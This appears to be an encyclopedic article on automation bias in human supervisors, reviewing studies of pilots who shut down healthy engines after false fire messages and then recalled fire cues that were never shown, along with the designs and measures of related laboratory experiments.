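# Automation-induced commission errors and false memory of cues in human supervisors of automated systems

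## Supervising an automated aid and the errors it can cause

An automation-induced commission error is the mistake of following an automated system's wrong alarm or recommendation despite available evidence against it. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1990s, at first mostly with pilots and students in flight simulations, and later with people who use process-control systems, medical software and artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who make the error also misremember it. For example, pilots who had shut down a healthy engine in a simulator later recalled signs of fire that the simulator never produced.

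The people who make these errors are supervisors, who monitor an automated system and can accept, reject or override its actions or recommendations. Much of an airline pilot's work is this kind of supervision. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described flight computers that already flew the aircraft, calculated fuel-efficient paths and diagnosed malfunctions. An automated aid is the part of such a system that detects events, diagnoses faults or recommends actions to the supervisor.

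Suppose a cockpit display announces a fire in the right engine and recommends shutting that engine down, but the engine's temperature, oil pressure and vibration all read normal. A cue is any reading, signal or sensation that bears on what state the system is in, and these normal readings are contrary cues because they conflict with the alarm. The pilot can shut the engine down at once or look at the other instruments first. Checking an aid's output against independent cues before acting on it is called verification. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), an article on pilots' judgement, treats this as a search for coherence, in which the pilot asks whether the readings agree with each other and with what the situation should produce. Here they do not, because an engine on fire should not show a normal temperature.

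Verifying an automated aid takes effort, even when evidence that could contradict it is easy to reach. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis. To check it, a student had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, and the most complex faults also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened. These checks competed with other work, since the student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

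### Commission errors, omission errors and some hard cases

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two errors that an automated aid can cause. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to an event because the aid did not signal it. The cockpit example would be an omission error if the engine were on fire and its temperature were climbing, but the display stayed blank and the pilot did nothing.

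Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, connect these errors to Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in the use of warning systems. Compliance is acting because a warning sounds, and reliance is taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors. Many authors, however, use "reliance" for both behaviors.

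A commission error occurs when an automated aid is wrong, cues that contradict it are accessible, and the person follows the aid.

A commission error occurs only when the aid is wrong, so it depends partly on luck. A pilot who follows the aid and shuts down a burning engine without checking the gauges has not committed one, despite behaving exactly like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine. A supervisor can go years without checking and never appear in a count of commission errors, because the aid happened to be right each time.

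It is harder to say when contradictory evidence counts as accessible. If the engine had a single fire detector and no other instrument, and the detector failed, the pilot's mistake would be serious but would not be a commission error, since nothing could have shown that the alarm was false. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make the same distinction: a pilot who obeys a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, while a pilot who does so with no contradictory evidence available is not. For evidence that exists but is hard to reach, they propose that it is accessible if someone with the expertise of the role, making the best mental effort, could recognise it as contradictory, but not if design or workload makes it unreasonably difficult to reach. They apply this to Lavender, an Israeli military system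 that generated lists of targets, which analysts reportedly approved after a few seconds each. If the analysts had no time to verify the targets, they argue, the resulting deaths are cases of wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Responsibility then shifts from the analysts towards whoever set the pace.

This exemption for workload seems right for extreme cases, but it cannot apply much more widely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that poor monitoring of automation arises specifically when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. If a heavy workload were enough to make evidence inaccessible, the exemption would exclude many of the cases the concept is meant to describe. A busy pilot who could have spared two seconds to check the temperature gauge still makes a commission error.

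Suppose instead that the pilot checks the temperature gauge, but it is also faulty and reads high, so the pilot concludes that the fire is real. If there was no other way to check, no accessible cue contradicted the alarm, and the shutdown resulted from two instrument failures. If normal oil pressure and vibration readings were in plain view, the three conditions hold and the shutdown counts as a commission error, although the pilot verified incompletely rather than not at all. Experimenters need to distinguish these two situations to interpret such errors.

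In the first study of Skitka's report, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Some had an automated aid, which they knew could miss events or give faulty directions. They also knew that every other instrument was always accurate. The aid's directive conflicted with those instruments on six occasions, and the students with the aid followed it on an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student never followed it, while 23.1 percent followed it every time.

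Outside the laboratory, the contrary cue may be less reliable than the aid. Suppose the vibration sensor often fails and the fire alarm almost never does. A pilot who notices normal vibration but shuts the engine down anyway has acted sensibly, even if the alarm was false. Alberdi and colleagues, paraphrasing Skitka's earlier work, require that the indicators against the aid be "more valid or reliable", which would exclude this case. Under the looser definition, any accessible contrary cue is enough, so the shutdown is a commission error. This definition has the advantage of leaving open whether the shutdown was unreasonable, a point on which the explanations disagree.

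A person follows the aid only if they act because of its output. A pilot who shuts the engine down after smelling smoke, without having seen the display, has not followed it. Experimenters usually cannot observe this directly. Skitka scored any response that matched the aid's directive as a commission error, which is reasonable when the instruments gave no other ground for the response. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software for analysing tissue images, adopts a narrower measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues. It counts only cases in which a person first makes a correct judgement and then gives it up for the system's wrong one. This measure shows the influence of the advice clearly and suits a pathologist who examines a slide before seeing the software's estimate. It does not suit the cockpit, where the alarm usually comes before the pilot has formed any opinion about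 the engine.

Experimenters can measure how much an aid increases omission errors because people also miss events without one. In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Across all 100 events, the aid still helped: students with it responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Commission errors have no unaided rate because people without an aid cannot follow its advice. The nearest substitute is to give people the same wrong advice from another source, such as a paper checklist or a colleague.

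### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea of automation bias in 1996, arguing that an aid can lead people to make decisions based on its advice without thoroughly analyzing the available information. That year, Mosier and colleagues described people as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase later authors have repeated. A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives the right answer. The pilot's heuristic is to accept the fire message as sufficient evidence of a fire. Automation bias in this sense is a way of making decisions that can lead to commission errors and omission errors, though with a good aid it usually leads to neither.

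Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system less than the situation requires. It typically begins before any alarm, as when a pilot in cruise stops scanning the engine instruments because the flight computer has always caught faults in the past. The term is contentious because this definition depends on a standard for how much checking is enough. Alberdi and colleagues report that researchers disagree about what complacency is and how to measure it, and they object to the term as a judgement on the operator. They cite Neville Moray, who argued that the problem is often the design of the automation, and Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who suggested that operators under high workload knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks.

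Trust is an attitude, the supervisor's expectation that the aid will do its job when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat it as one of the feelings on which misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) may depend. Trust predicts behaviour to some extent, since people who rate a tool as more trustworthy use it more often. But people can also rely on an aid they don't fully trust. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, though it announced 94 percent, and they still followed its wrong directives. Alberdi and colleagues studied clinicians reading breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas, and found that the software impaired some decisions even though its users said they mistrusted it. Such behaviour is not always irrational, because an aid that is right four times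 in five may be worth following when checking is laborious. But these findings show that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people checked.

These distinctions are clear enough in the cockpit but blur in the literature, partly because separate groups of researchers studied the same behaviour in different settings. Studies of complacency began with people monitoring automated processes, and studies of automation bias with people receiving advice. A person who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the instruments fits both descriptions. Manzey and colleagues therefore divide automation bias into two forms. In the first, the supervisor follows the aid without cross-checking, as a complacent monitor does. In the second, the supervisor has obtained contradictory information and still sides with the aid, which is a decision bias in the strict sense. Jovchevski and colleagues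 draw nearly the same distinction between weak and strong automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model in which complacency and automation bias overlap and attention plays a central role in both.

Researchers also use "automation bias" for both a cause and its effects. *Automation Bias*, the later study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applies the term to the errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that applies it to the tendency that results in the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, so the definition already includes one particular explanation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that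 some researchers cite automation bias as a mechanism that explains overreliance. Combining these last two usages means explaining overreliance by a tendency to over-rely. Saying that the pilot shut down the engine "because of automation bias" is informative only if the phrase means something more specific, such as that the pilot used the alarm instead of looking.

### Why people follow the aid, and why some misremember

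The puzzle has two steps. One is why people follow wrong advice that they could have checked. Ignorance is a poor answer in Skitka's experiment, where the students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were not. Researchers have offered several explanations:

- Withdrawn attention: the supervisor stops checking once an aid is there to do the work, or calls up a contrary cue without taking in what it shows, which is looking without seeing.
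- Confirmation bias: the supervisor, already believing the aid's diagnosis, seeks, reads or remembers evidence so that it fits.
- Discounting: the supervisor registers the contrary cue correctly and gives it too little weight.
- Reasonable reliance: following a highly dependable aid without checking is a sensible policy that occasionally fails.
- Preference for action: faced with an alarm, people would sooner do something than nothing, whatever its source.

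Several of these may be true at once, of different people or of the same person on different days.

Some supervisors then remember evidence that did not exist, which Mosier and colleagues called a phantom memory. Most of the explanations above do not predict this. A pilot who never looked at the temperature gauge has no reading to remember, and a pilot who saw a normal temperature and discounted it should remember a normal temperature. Confirmation bias extends to memory more easily, but it does not establish when the false memory formed. The pilot may have misread the gauge during the emergency, or may have supplied the high temperature afterwards, when asked for the reasons behind the shutdown. A misreading would make the false memory a record of how the error happened, but a temperature supplied afterwards would be a product of the error, and the pilot's account of what the instruments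 showed would then be no guide to why the pilot shut down the engine.

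## Pilots who shut down a healthy engine and recalled signs of fire

The research on false engine warnings grew out of work on checklists. Airline crews use checklists at every stage of a flight and in most emergencies. In the late 1980s, US accident investigators cited improper checklist use in several crashes. One proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items.

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two electronic checklist designs in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The manual design required the crew to acknowledge each item after completing it, while the automatic design sensed when an item was complete and marked it for the crew. A third condition used a paper checklist. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs. The automatic checklist was meant to give the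 crew a second, independent check on their work, but Degani and Palmer presented evidence that it could have a drawback.

### The wrong engine

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analysed an engine emergency that shows the drawback most clearly. It too compared two electronic checklists with paper. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. The trade publication Aviation Today later reported that 75 percent of the crews with the automatic checklist shut that engine down, compared with 25 percent of the crews with paper.

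This comparison is valuable because it shows how often crews make the error without the automated aid. Engine emergencies are confusing, and some crews will shut down the wrong engine whatever they are reading from. A quarter of the crews using paper did, so only the difference between the two groups' error rates can be attributed to the automation.

Mosier and colleagues concluded that the automatic checklist discouraged crews from gathering information and encouraged them to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of checking the aircraft's own systems. A paper checklist doesn't show the aircraft's state, so a crew that wants to know whether a valve is closed has to look at the valve's indicator. The automatic checklist displays whether the valve is closed, so the crew is no longer prompted to look at the indicator.

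Some crews had to carry out the steps from memory instead of reading them, and the researchers concluded that this also seemed to discourage information gathering, even though it involved no new technology. They thought the common factor was that the procedure had become more automatic, whether through a computer or a well-practised routine. If they are right, some of what looks like deference to a machine could be the ordinary tendency to finish a drill once something has started it.

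The percentages probably come from very few crews. The two papers share two authors and the same three kinds of checklist, so they very likely describe the same simulation. If twelve crews were divided evenly among the three checklists, each group would have four, and the result would be three crews out of four against one out of four. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of these eight crews were going to shut the engine down anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about half the time. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that automatic checklists triple the rate of error.

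### The false fire message

In 1998 Mosier and Skitka, with Susan Heers and Mark Burdick, published the study that made the engine fire the standard example of a commission error. The participants were professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether pilots make fewer errors when they are held accountable for their performance, and the study was the counterpart of an experiment with students. The pilots faced several kinds of automation failure, including problems that the automation did not announce, which they could miss, and a false fire message, which they could wrongly follow.

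According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. One display, the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), shows engine readings and alerts the crew to faults. The researchers programmed it to give a false warning of an engine fire. As the pilots prepared for the flights, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. None of the five showed a fire.

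Every pilot who faced the message shut the engine down, though Aviation Today reports "virtually all". Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These answers make it hard to blame the error on ignorance. The pilots had heard shortly before what other evidence to look for, and they knew the rule for using it. The questionnaire is weaker evidence of what they believed in the air, because pilots who have just been reminded of five other indicators can easily guess the approved answer when asked whether one is enough. They may also have held that view all along, but it may have had little influence on what they did when the message appeared.

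A result of 100 percent is fairly informative even with a small sample. If 24 pilots faced a false message and all 24 complied, for instance, the true rate among such pilots would be unlikely to be much below 86 percent. But each pilot faced only one such message, a limitation that a larger sample would not remove. Skitka's students had six opportunities each, spread over three kinds of event. They complied less often, but this does not show that professionals are more credulous than students, because the situations differed. The students were deciding whether to press a button for a gauge or a point on a map, while the pilots had what appeared to be a burning engine, which may be more likely to prompt people to act.

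The study also had no equivalent of the paper checklist, such as a group of pilots who received the same false report from a colleague or from a single old-fashioned warning light. It is therefore unclear how much of the compliance was due to the automation. Perhaps nearly every pilot would shut down an engine on any plausible report of fire. Aviation Today raised another possibility, that pilots comply more from self-doubt than from faith in the computer, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding of the situation before suspecting a hardware or programming error.

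Some of the pilots might also have had a reason to disregard the missing signs. Mosier later described the experiments as part-task simulations, which reproduce only some of a pilot's tasks. A missing sign of fire, which would be evidence against a fire in an aircraft, might only mean that nobody had programmed it into the simulator. The reminder about the five indicators makes this explanation less plausible, because it told the pilots that those signs were available. The stakes were still lower than in flight, however, because shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody.

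Because all the pilots made the error, the study cannot show what distinguishes pilots who would resist a false message from those who would not. Mosier's 2009 article, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots also shut down the engine, so the difference in errors must have come from the other events in the flights. They may have checked the engine and shut it down anyway, or the fire message may have been the one event that stopped them from checking.

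### Signs that were never there

When the pilots described how they had reached their decision, 67 percent reported a phantom memory of at least one further sign of fire. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier adds that the pilots justified the shutdown by citing these signs, which had not been present.

Every pilot who saw the message shut the engine down, so the share who recalled signs of fire is 67 percent whether it is counted among those who saw the message or those who made the error. This estimate is much less precise than the 100 percent who shut the engine down. In a group of 24, it would mean 16 pilots, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 85 percent. Even 45 percent would be a strikingly large share of professionals to report evidence that did not exist.

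The recollections fit the pilots' questionnaire answers. A pilot who believes that a message alone does not justify shutting down an engine can defend having done so only if there was other evidence. Two-thirds of the pilots reported such evidence, while the remaining third reported none and so, by their own account, had broken their own rule. This pattern could come from memories adjusted afterwards to make the shutdown look reasonable, or from honest misreadings during the emergency. All the reports came after the decision, which makes it hard to tell the two apart.

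These reports are also hard to interpret. A pilot explaining a shutdown to researchers may say the temperature was high because they have a memory of the gauge, or because they believed there was a fire and inferred that the temperature must have been high. Both pilots would be counted as having a phantom memory.

The most serious gap is that the study did not test the memory of pilots who had flown the same route without a fire message. People misremember instrument readings for many reasons unrelated to alarms, and a pilot had to misremember only one of five indicators to be counted. If each pilot had a one-in-five chance of misremembering each indicator, independently of the others, about 67 percent would misremember at least one. That error rate would not be surprising for details of a busy flight. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether pilots misremember at this rate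 anyway, or whether their errors tend to suggest fire only after they have seen a fire message. The second seems much more likely to me than that two-thirds of pilots routinely report a fire signal after an uneventful flight.

Because every pilot shut down the engine, the study also cannot show whether the false memories came from the shutdown or from the message. Separating the two would require a comparison with pilots who saw the message but left the engine running. If only the pilots who shut down the engine recalled extra signs, the likely source would be the act itself or the need to defend it. If both groups recalled them, the message would be the more likely source.

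There is also no record of where the pilots looked. A pilot who misread the engine temperature, one who read it correctly but later forgot it, and one who never looked at it could all give the same account in the debriefing.

Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* nevertheless presents phantom memory as an example of "false coherence", the tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there, and suggests that pilots may not notice inconsistent readings even when these are in front of them. That may well be true, but accounts given afterwards cannot establish what pilots noticed at the time. The article also suggests that experience can work against pilots by strengthening such expectations. Experienced pilots do know more about what accompanies an engine fire, so they have more material from which to construct a false memory. But to show that experience is responsible,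 researchers would need to put novices through the same false alarm and compare what the two groups recall.

### The same false memories in two-person crews

Airliners normally have two pilots, and the second might be expected to prevent this kind of mistake. One can read the instruments while the other deals with the warning, and either can object if the other describes a reading that was not there. Mosier and Skitka, with Melisa Dunbar and Lori McDonnell, therefore studied professional crews. They presented early results at a conference in 1998 and published a full article in 2001.

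*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* describes the same false memories in both the 1998 and the 2001 studies. Pilots recalled several indicators that confirmed the fire and gave them as reasons for shutting down the engine. The finding therefore does not rest on one group of pilots or depend on a pilot having to handle the emergency alone.

The crew study is not a fully independent confirmation of the solo-pilot study. The same two researchers led both, and the crews, like the solo pilots, gave their accounts after the event. Two pilots who handled an emergency together are also not independent witnesses. If the captain says during the shutdown that the temperature is climbing, the first officer may later remember a climbing temperature without having looked at the gauge. Conversation could therefore spread a false memory between the pilots, though it could also correct one.

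These studies do not show whether a second pilot makes false memories rarer. Skitka notes that the crew simulation at NASA Ames tested only two-person crews, with no matching group of pilots flying alone. Comparing its results with those of the earlier solo study would mean comparing different pilots on different occasions, so any difference could come from something other than crew size. Skitka's own experiment with students included both individuals and pairs and found no difference in their errors, but it counted responses to the aid, not what the students remembered of the instruments.

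## How the experiments are built and what their measures can show

The engine-fire studies did not show how often pilots would have made the same errors without an automated aid, or where they looked before they acted. Researchers have designed other experiments, most of them with students, to address one or both of these questions.

### A flight task with and without an aid

The students in Skitka's experiments used W/PANES, a flight simulation that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in 1989. Its screen has four quadrants. In one, the student uses a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a drifting circle, which takes constant attention. Another shows a map on which the aircraft passes red and blue triangles, and at each triangle the student presses the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position. A third shows gauges whose pointers occasionally enter a red zone.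 When one does, the student presses that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges go red together. If the student doesn't respond, the gauge returns to normal after ten seconds. The fourth quadrant displays the automated aid's messages.

Each student flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, with 100 events in total: 22 triangles, 22 cases of three gauges going red and 56 cases of a single gauge going red. Half of the students had the aid, which gave no message for six events and gave six false directives. The other half flew the same trials without any messages.

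Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events the aid did not announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its false directives but still did better overall.

The aid improved students' responses when it worked and worsened them when it failed. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid gave 83.03 correct responses on average, and students without it gave 71.85. Subtracting these figures from the overall totals of 88.67 and 83.68 gives the scores on the twelve planted failures, which were 5.64 with the aid and 11.83 without it. The aid therefore added about eleven correct responses and lost about six, even though it failed every five or six minutes. A student who used the aid and also checked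 it could in principle have had the gain without the loss, but the students' reliance on it was clearly not disastrous, since they still gave about five more correct responses overall.

The unaided students scored 11.83 out of 12, far above their 82 percent on ordinary events, and the scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. Skitka counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing, so even pressing the wrong button counted as awareness, while an ordinary event required the right button. When the aided students received false directives, a student who received no message could probably often be right by doing nothing. The contrast between 41 and 3 percent still holds because Skitka scored both groups by the same rule, but 3 percent is not a good estimate of how often unaided people make mistakes in general.

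W/PANES provides strong evidence that an aid changes what people do, but much weaker evidence about why. The instruments stayed on the screen throughout, and Skitka measured button presses and tracking, not gaze. A student who followed a false directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen a normal reading and disregarded it. Students knew that the instruments were always accurate, so one who had read a gauge had no good reason to believe the aid instead, though the drifting circle demanded attention and may have been a good reason not to read the gauge at all. A preference for action could also explain the result. As Skitka points out, the aid's directives always told students to do something, while the instruments generally called for doing nothing or for a different action.

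### Readings that stay hidden until someone clicks

Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system that lets researchers observe checking. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it, so the computer's log lists every reading the student called up before ordering a repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm stays red if the student ordered it for the wrong fault. The student also has to record carbon dioxide levels and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

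The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis unambiguously. They could then calculate a verification score:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings required

If the aid reports a leaking valve and confirming this takes four readings, a student who opens three of them scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Opening readings beyond those four does not raise the score. For the most complex faults, Manzey and colleagues required two readings and two interventions in the system, and counted all four equally. A student who opened both readings but skipped both interventions would score 0.5.

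The score depends heavily on which readings the researchers include. Manzey and colleagues also calculated a looser version that covered every relevant reading, meaning any that could help with the check. If a diagnosis has three necessary readings and six relevant ones, a student who opens only the necessary three scores 1 on the strict measure and 0.5 on the loose one. A falling loose score may therefore mean only that students have learned which checks they can skip. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, an earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, based its score on relevant readings, so its figures are not directly comparable with the later strict scores. Group averages are also ambiguous, because an average of 0.92 could mean that everybody occasionally skips a reading or that a twelfth of the students never check anything while the rest check everything.

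A low score just before a commission error is direct evidence of withdrawn attention, since a student cannot misread or discount a reading that never appeared on the screen. It does not fully exclude misreading or discounting, because a student who opened three of the four necessary readings may have misread or dismissed one that contradicted the aid. A perfect score rules out skipped checks but does not indicate how the student interpreted the readings.

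Manzey and colleagues therefore also measured how long students spent on each reading. Someone who notices a contradiction will probably slow down to work out what is wrong, and the students who caught the aid's error did slow down. A student who kept to the usual pace probably noticed nothing, but could also have seen the contradiction and instantly dismissed it.

Another advantage of the design over W/PANES is that one group diagnosed the same faults without an aid, so the researchers could check whether the fault the aid got wrong was too hard. Thirteen of the 14 students in that group identified that fault correctly.

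However, hiding the readings makes every check in AutoCAMS a deliberate act that takes time from other tasks. In a cockpit, a pilot can check a temperature with a glance, and may notice an odd reading without looking for one. Students using AutoCAMS could therefore skip more checks than they would with ordinary instruments, so the simulation is better suited to comparing groups than to estimating how often real supervisors fail to check.

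### One surprise failure per person

Real automated aids seldom fail, so a supervisor has usually seen many correct diagnoses before meeting a wrong one. Experimenters reproduce this with a first-failure design, in which an aid works correctly for some time and then gives its first wrong output. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the aid was right throughout the practice trials and then correctly diagnosed 18 faults over three 40-minute blocks before it got one wrong. The researchers had nevertheless told the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis.

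The weakness of this design is that each person provides only one observation, either an error or no error. Each of the three aided groups in that experiment had 14 students. In one group, seven followed the wrong diagnosis, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 50 to 25 percent, an experimenter would need about 58 people in each of two groups. Each student attended two sessions of four and a half hours, so a comparison that size would take more than a thousand hours of participants' time.

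The shortage is worse when researchers try to explain the errors, because participants who reject the wrong diagnosis provide no errors to study. A later experiment with 88 students produced only eleven commission errors, which the researchers had to divide among several possible causes.

People change their behaviour once they have caught the aid failing, so letting it fail several times is an imperfect remedy. Bahner and colleagues had the aid handle nine faults correctly, stay silent at the tenth, handle the next two correctly, stay silent at the thirteenth and give a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. Of the students who had met no failures in training, 80 percent missed the first silent fault but only 22 percent missed the second, by which time they had learned that the alarm could fail. The group had at most a dozen members, so these percentages are rough, but the drop is steep.

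Wrong diagnoses have a similar effect. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports an experiment with 88 students that Manzey and colleagues also included in their 2012 article. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all 88 received one at the end. The final one misled nine of the 44 students who had not seen one before and two of the 44 who had.

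These results make Skitka's figure of 65 percent harder to interpret, because it averages over six false directives per student. If students who caught one became more careful afterwards, the rate at the first false directive would have been higher than 65 percent. Skitka varied the order of the trials between students, but this only spreads any such learning evenly over the events and does not remove it. First-failure experiments avoid this problem, though Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory are a poor substitute for the months or years in which supervisors get used to a real system.

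### Stopping the simulation to ask what people saw

The AutoCAMS log records that a reading appeared on the screen, but not whether the student took it in. To find out, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as the student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The last question matters because a student can tell some faults apart only by comparing two readings, such as a tank level and a flow.

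The interruption had to be unexpected because students who knew questions were coming would probably memorise the readings. The researchers told all the students that the session would last five 30-minute blocks, but stopped it after one block for some and after four for the rest.

The researchers classified each commission error by comparing the student's answers with the log. If the student had not opened all the necessary readings, the error counted as incomplete verification. If the student had opened them all but could not report what they showed, it counted as verification without awareness. If the student had opened them all and could report that they contradicted the aid, but had followed the aid anyway, it counted as discounting.

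Of the methods in this field, this one comes closest to testing these explanations against one another, and it asks people about readings they opened very recently. But a student who doesn't report a reading may still have noticed it and then forgotten it when accepting the wrong diagnosis. The students who rejected that diagnosis provide a useful check. They answered the same questions, so their answers show how often people forget readings they evidently used, and a few of them could not recall everything either.

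False answers are harder to classify than missing ones. A student might open a flow reading that is far too low and report a moment later that it was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. The student may have paid no attention to the number and guessed, or may have looked at it attentively but misread it because of the diagnosis, which would be confirmation bias. The researchers classify both cases as verification without awareness, so their method separates looking without seeing from discounting much better than it separates either from a biased reading.

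The questions also work only once, because a student who has answered them knows what the experiment is about and will watch the readings differently. This is another reason such experiments yield one observation per person.

### Recording where people look

Some displays, including those in W/PANES and most cockpits, always show every reading, so researchers can't use clicks to tell when someone checks one. An eye tracker can partly replace clicks by recording where the person's gaze rests. Each pause on one spot, usually a fraction of a second long, is called a fixation.

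Experimenters can learn more from the absence of a fixation than from its presence. If a pilot never looked near the temperature gauge, the pilot almost certainly did not misread or discount the temperature, although people can notice a flashing light or a moving pointer from the corner of the eye. A fixation does not prove that the pilot noticed the reading, because people can look straight at something and fail to notice it while their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the indicator of the automation's current mode and still made errors about the mode. An experimenter who treated every fixation as a successful check would conclude that those pilots knew the mode and ignored it.

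The length of a look also gives some evidence of what a person noticed. Manzey and colleagues cite another study, by Schriver and others, which found that expert pilots gave more attention to the cues relevant to a failure when a failure occurred, and that more attention to those cues was associated with more accurate decisions. A long or repeated look at a contrary cue therefore suggests that the person has noticed something wrong. A short look is harder to interpret, since a normal temperature takes only a moment to read. To establish what a person took from a fixation, the experimenter still has to ask, or observe a response that depends on the reading.

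### Written scenarios with all the evidence in view

Skitka instead made the contrary cue impossible to overlook. In the first of three scenario studies, 70 students read about a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Before going on, each student had to state correctly which engine each source implied turning off.

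The students then chose an engine in 18 versions of the situation. The computer and the gauges were each right 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time, in every combination. The nearest airport was close in half of the versions and far away in the other half. A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and a choice that followed the gauges scored −1. Since the design treated the two sources alike, people with no preference between them should average zero. If people discount gauges simply because a computer disagrees with them, the average should be positive. If it is zero, the errors in W/PANES more likely arose because students did not check.

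The average score was almost exactly zero, but that could hide opposite preferences in different people. Individual scores in the aircraft study clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this to mean that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. The same clusters would also be expected if students weighed reliability correctly and consistently favored one source only in ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 versions, the gauges in six, and the two were equal in the other six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in ties would score (6 − 6 + 6) ÷ 18, or +0.33. Siding with the gauges in ties would give −0.33.

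Scenarios can also separate a preference for action from a preference for computers, which W/PANES could not. In the aircraft story both sources recommend turning off an engine, so someone who just wants to act has no reason to favour the computer. Skitka's other two scenarios concerned a car that might be overheating and a nuclear reactor that might need an emergency shutdown. For half of the students the computer reported a problem while the gauges were normal, and for the other half the gauges showed a problem while the computer reported none. Someone who favours computers should side with the computer in both versions, while someone who favours action should side with whichever source reports a problem.

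The method tests the withdrawn-attention explanation only by ruling out alternatives, and it does not rule them out completely. The students had no circle to track, and they read the exact reliability of each source, which supervisors rarely know. They also read that the computer and gauges conflicted, so they did not have to detect the conflict themselves. People who weigh two percentages sensibly on paper might still dismiss a gauge when an alarm is sounding and they already believe there is a fire.

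### Questions after the event

Interviews and questionnaires give the weakest evidence about what happened during an emergency, because people answer them after they have acted and know what happened next. But Mosier and colleagues used them to find phantom memories, which a record of clicks or eye movements could never reveal by itself. It might help to ask pilots what the temperature gauge showed, instead of how they reached their decision, and to allow "I did not look" as an answer. Researchers would then have less to infer, though a pilot could still sincerely remember a reading that was never there.

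Answers given after the task can also mislead researchers about causes. Skitka asked the students with the aid to estimate how often it had given inappropriate directives. Those who gave higher estimates had followed fewer of the false directives, with a correlation of −0.44. Distrust may have led these students to check more carefully, or their high estimates may be a result of careful checking, since students who caught the false directives would have counted more of them. Reichenbach and colleagues asked about trust before every block as well as at the end, so they had ratings from before the final failure.

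## The case for withdrawn attention

According to the withdrawn-attention explanation, a supervisor who makes a commission error uses only the alarm as evidence, though they may reason sensibly from it. Parasuraman and Manzey made the fullest case for this view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

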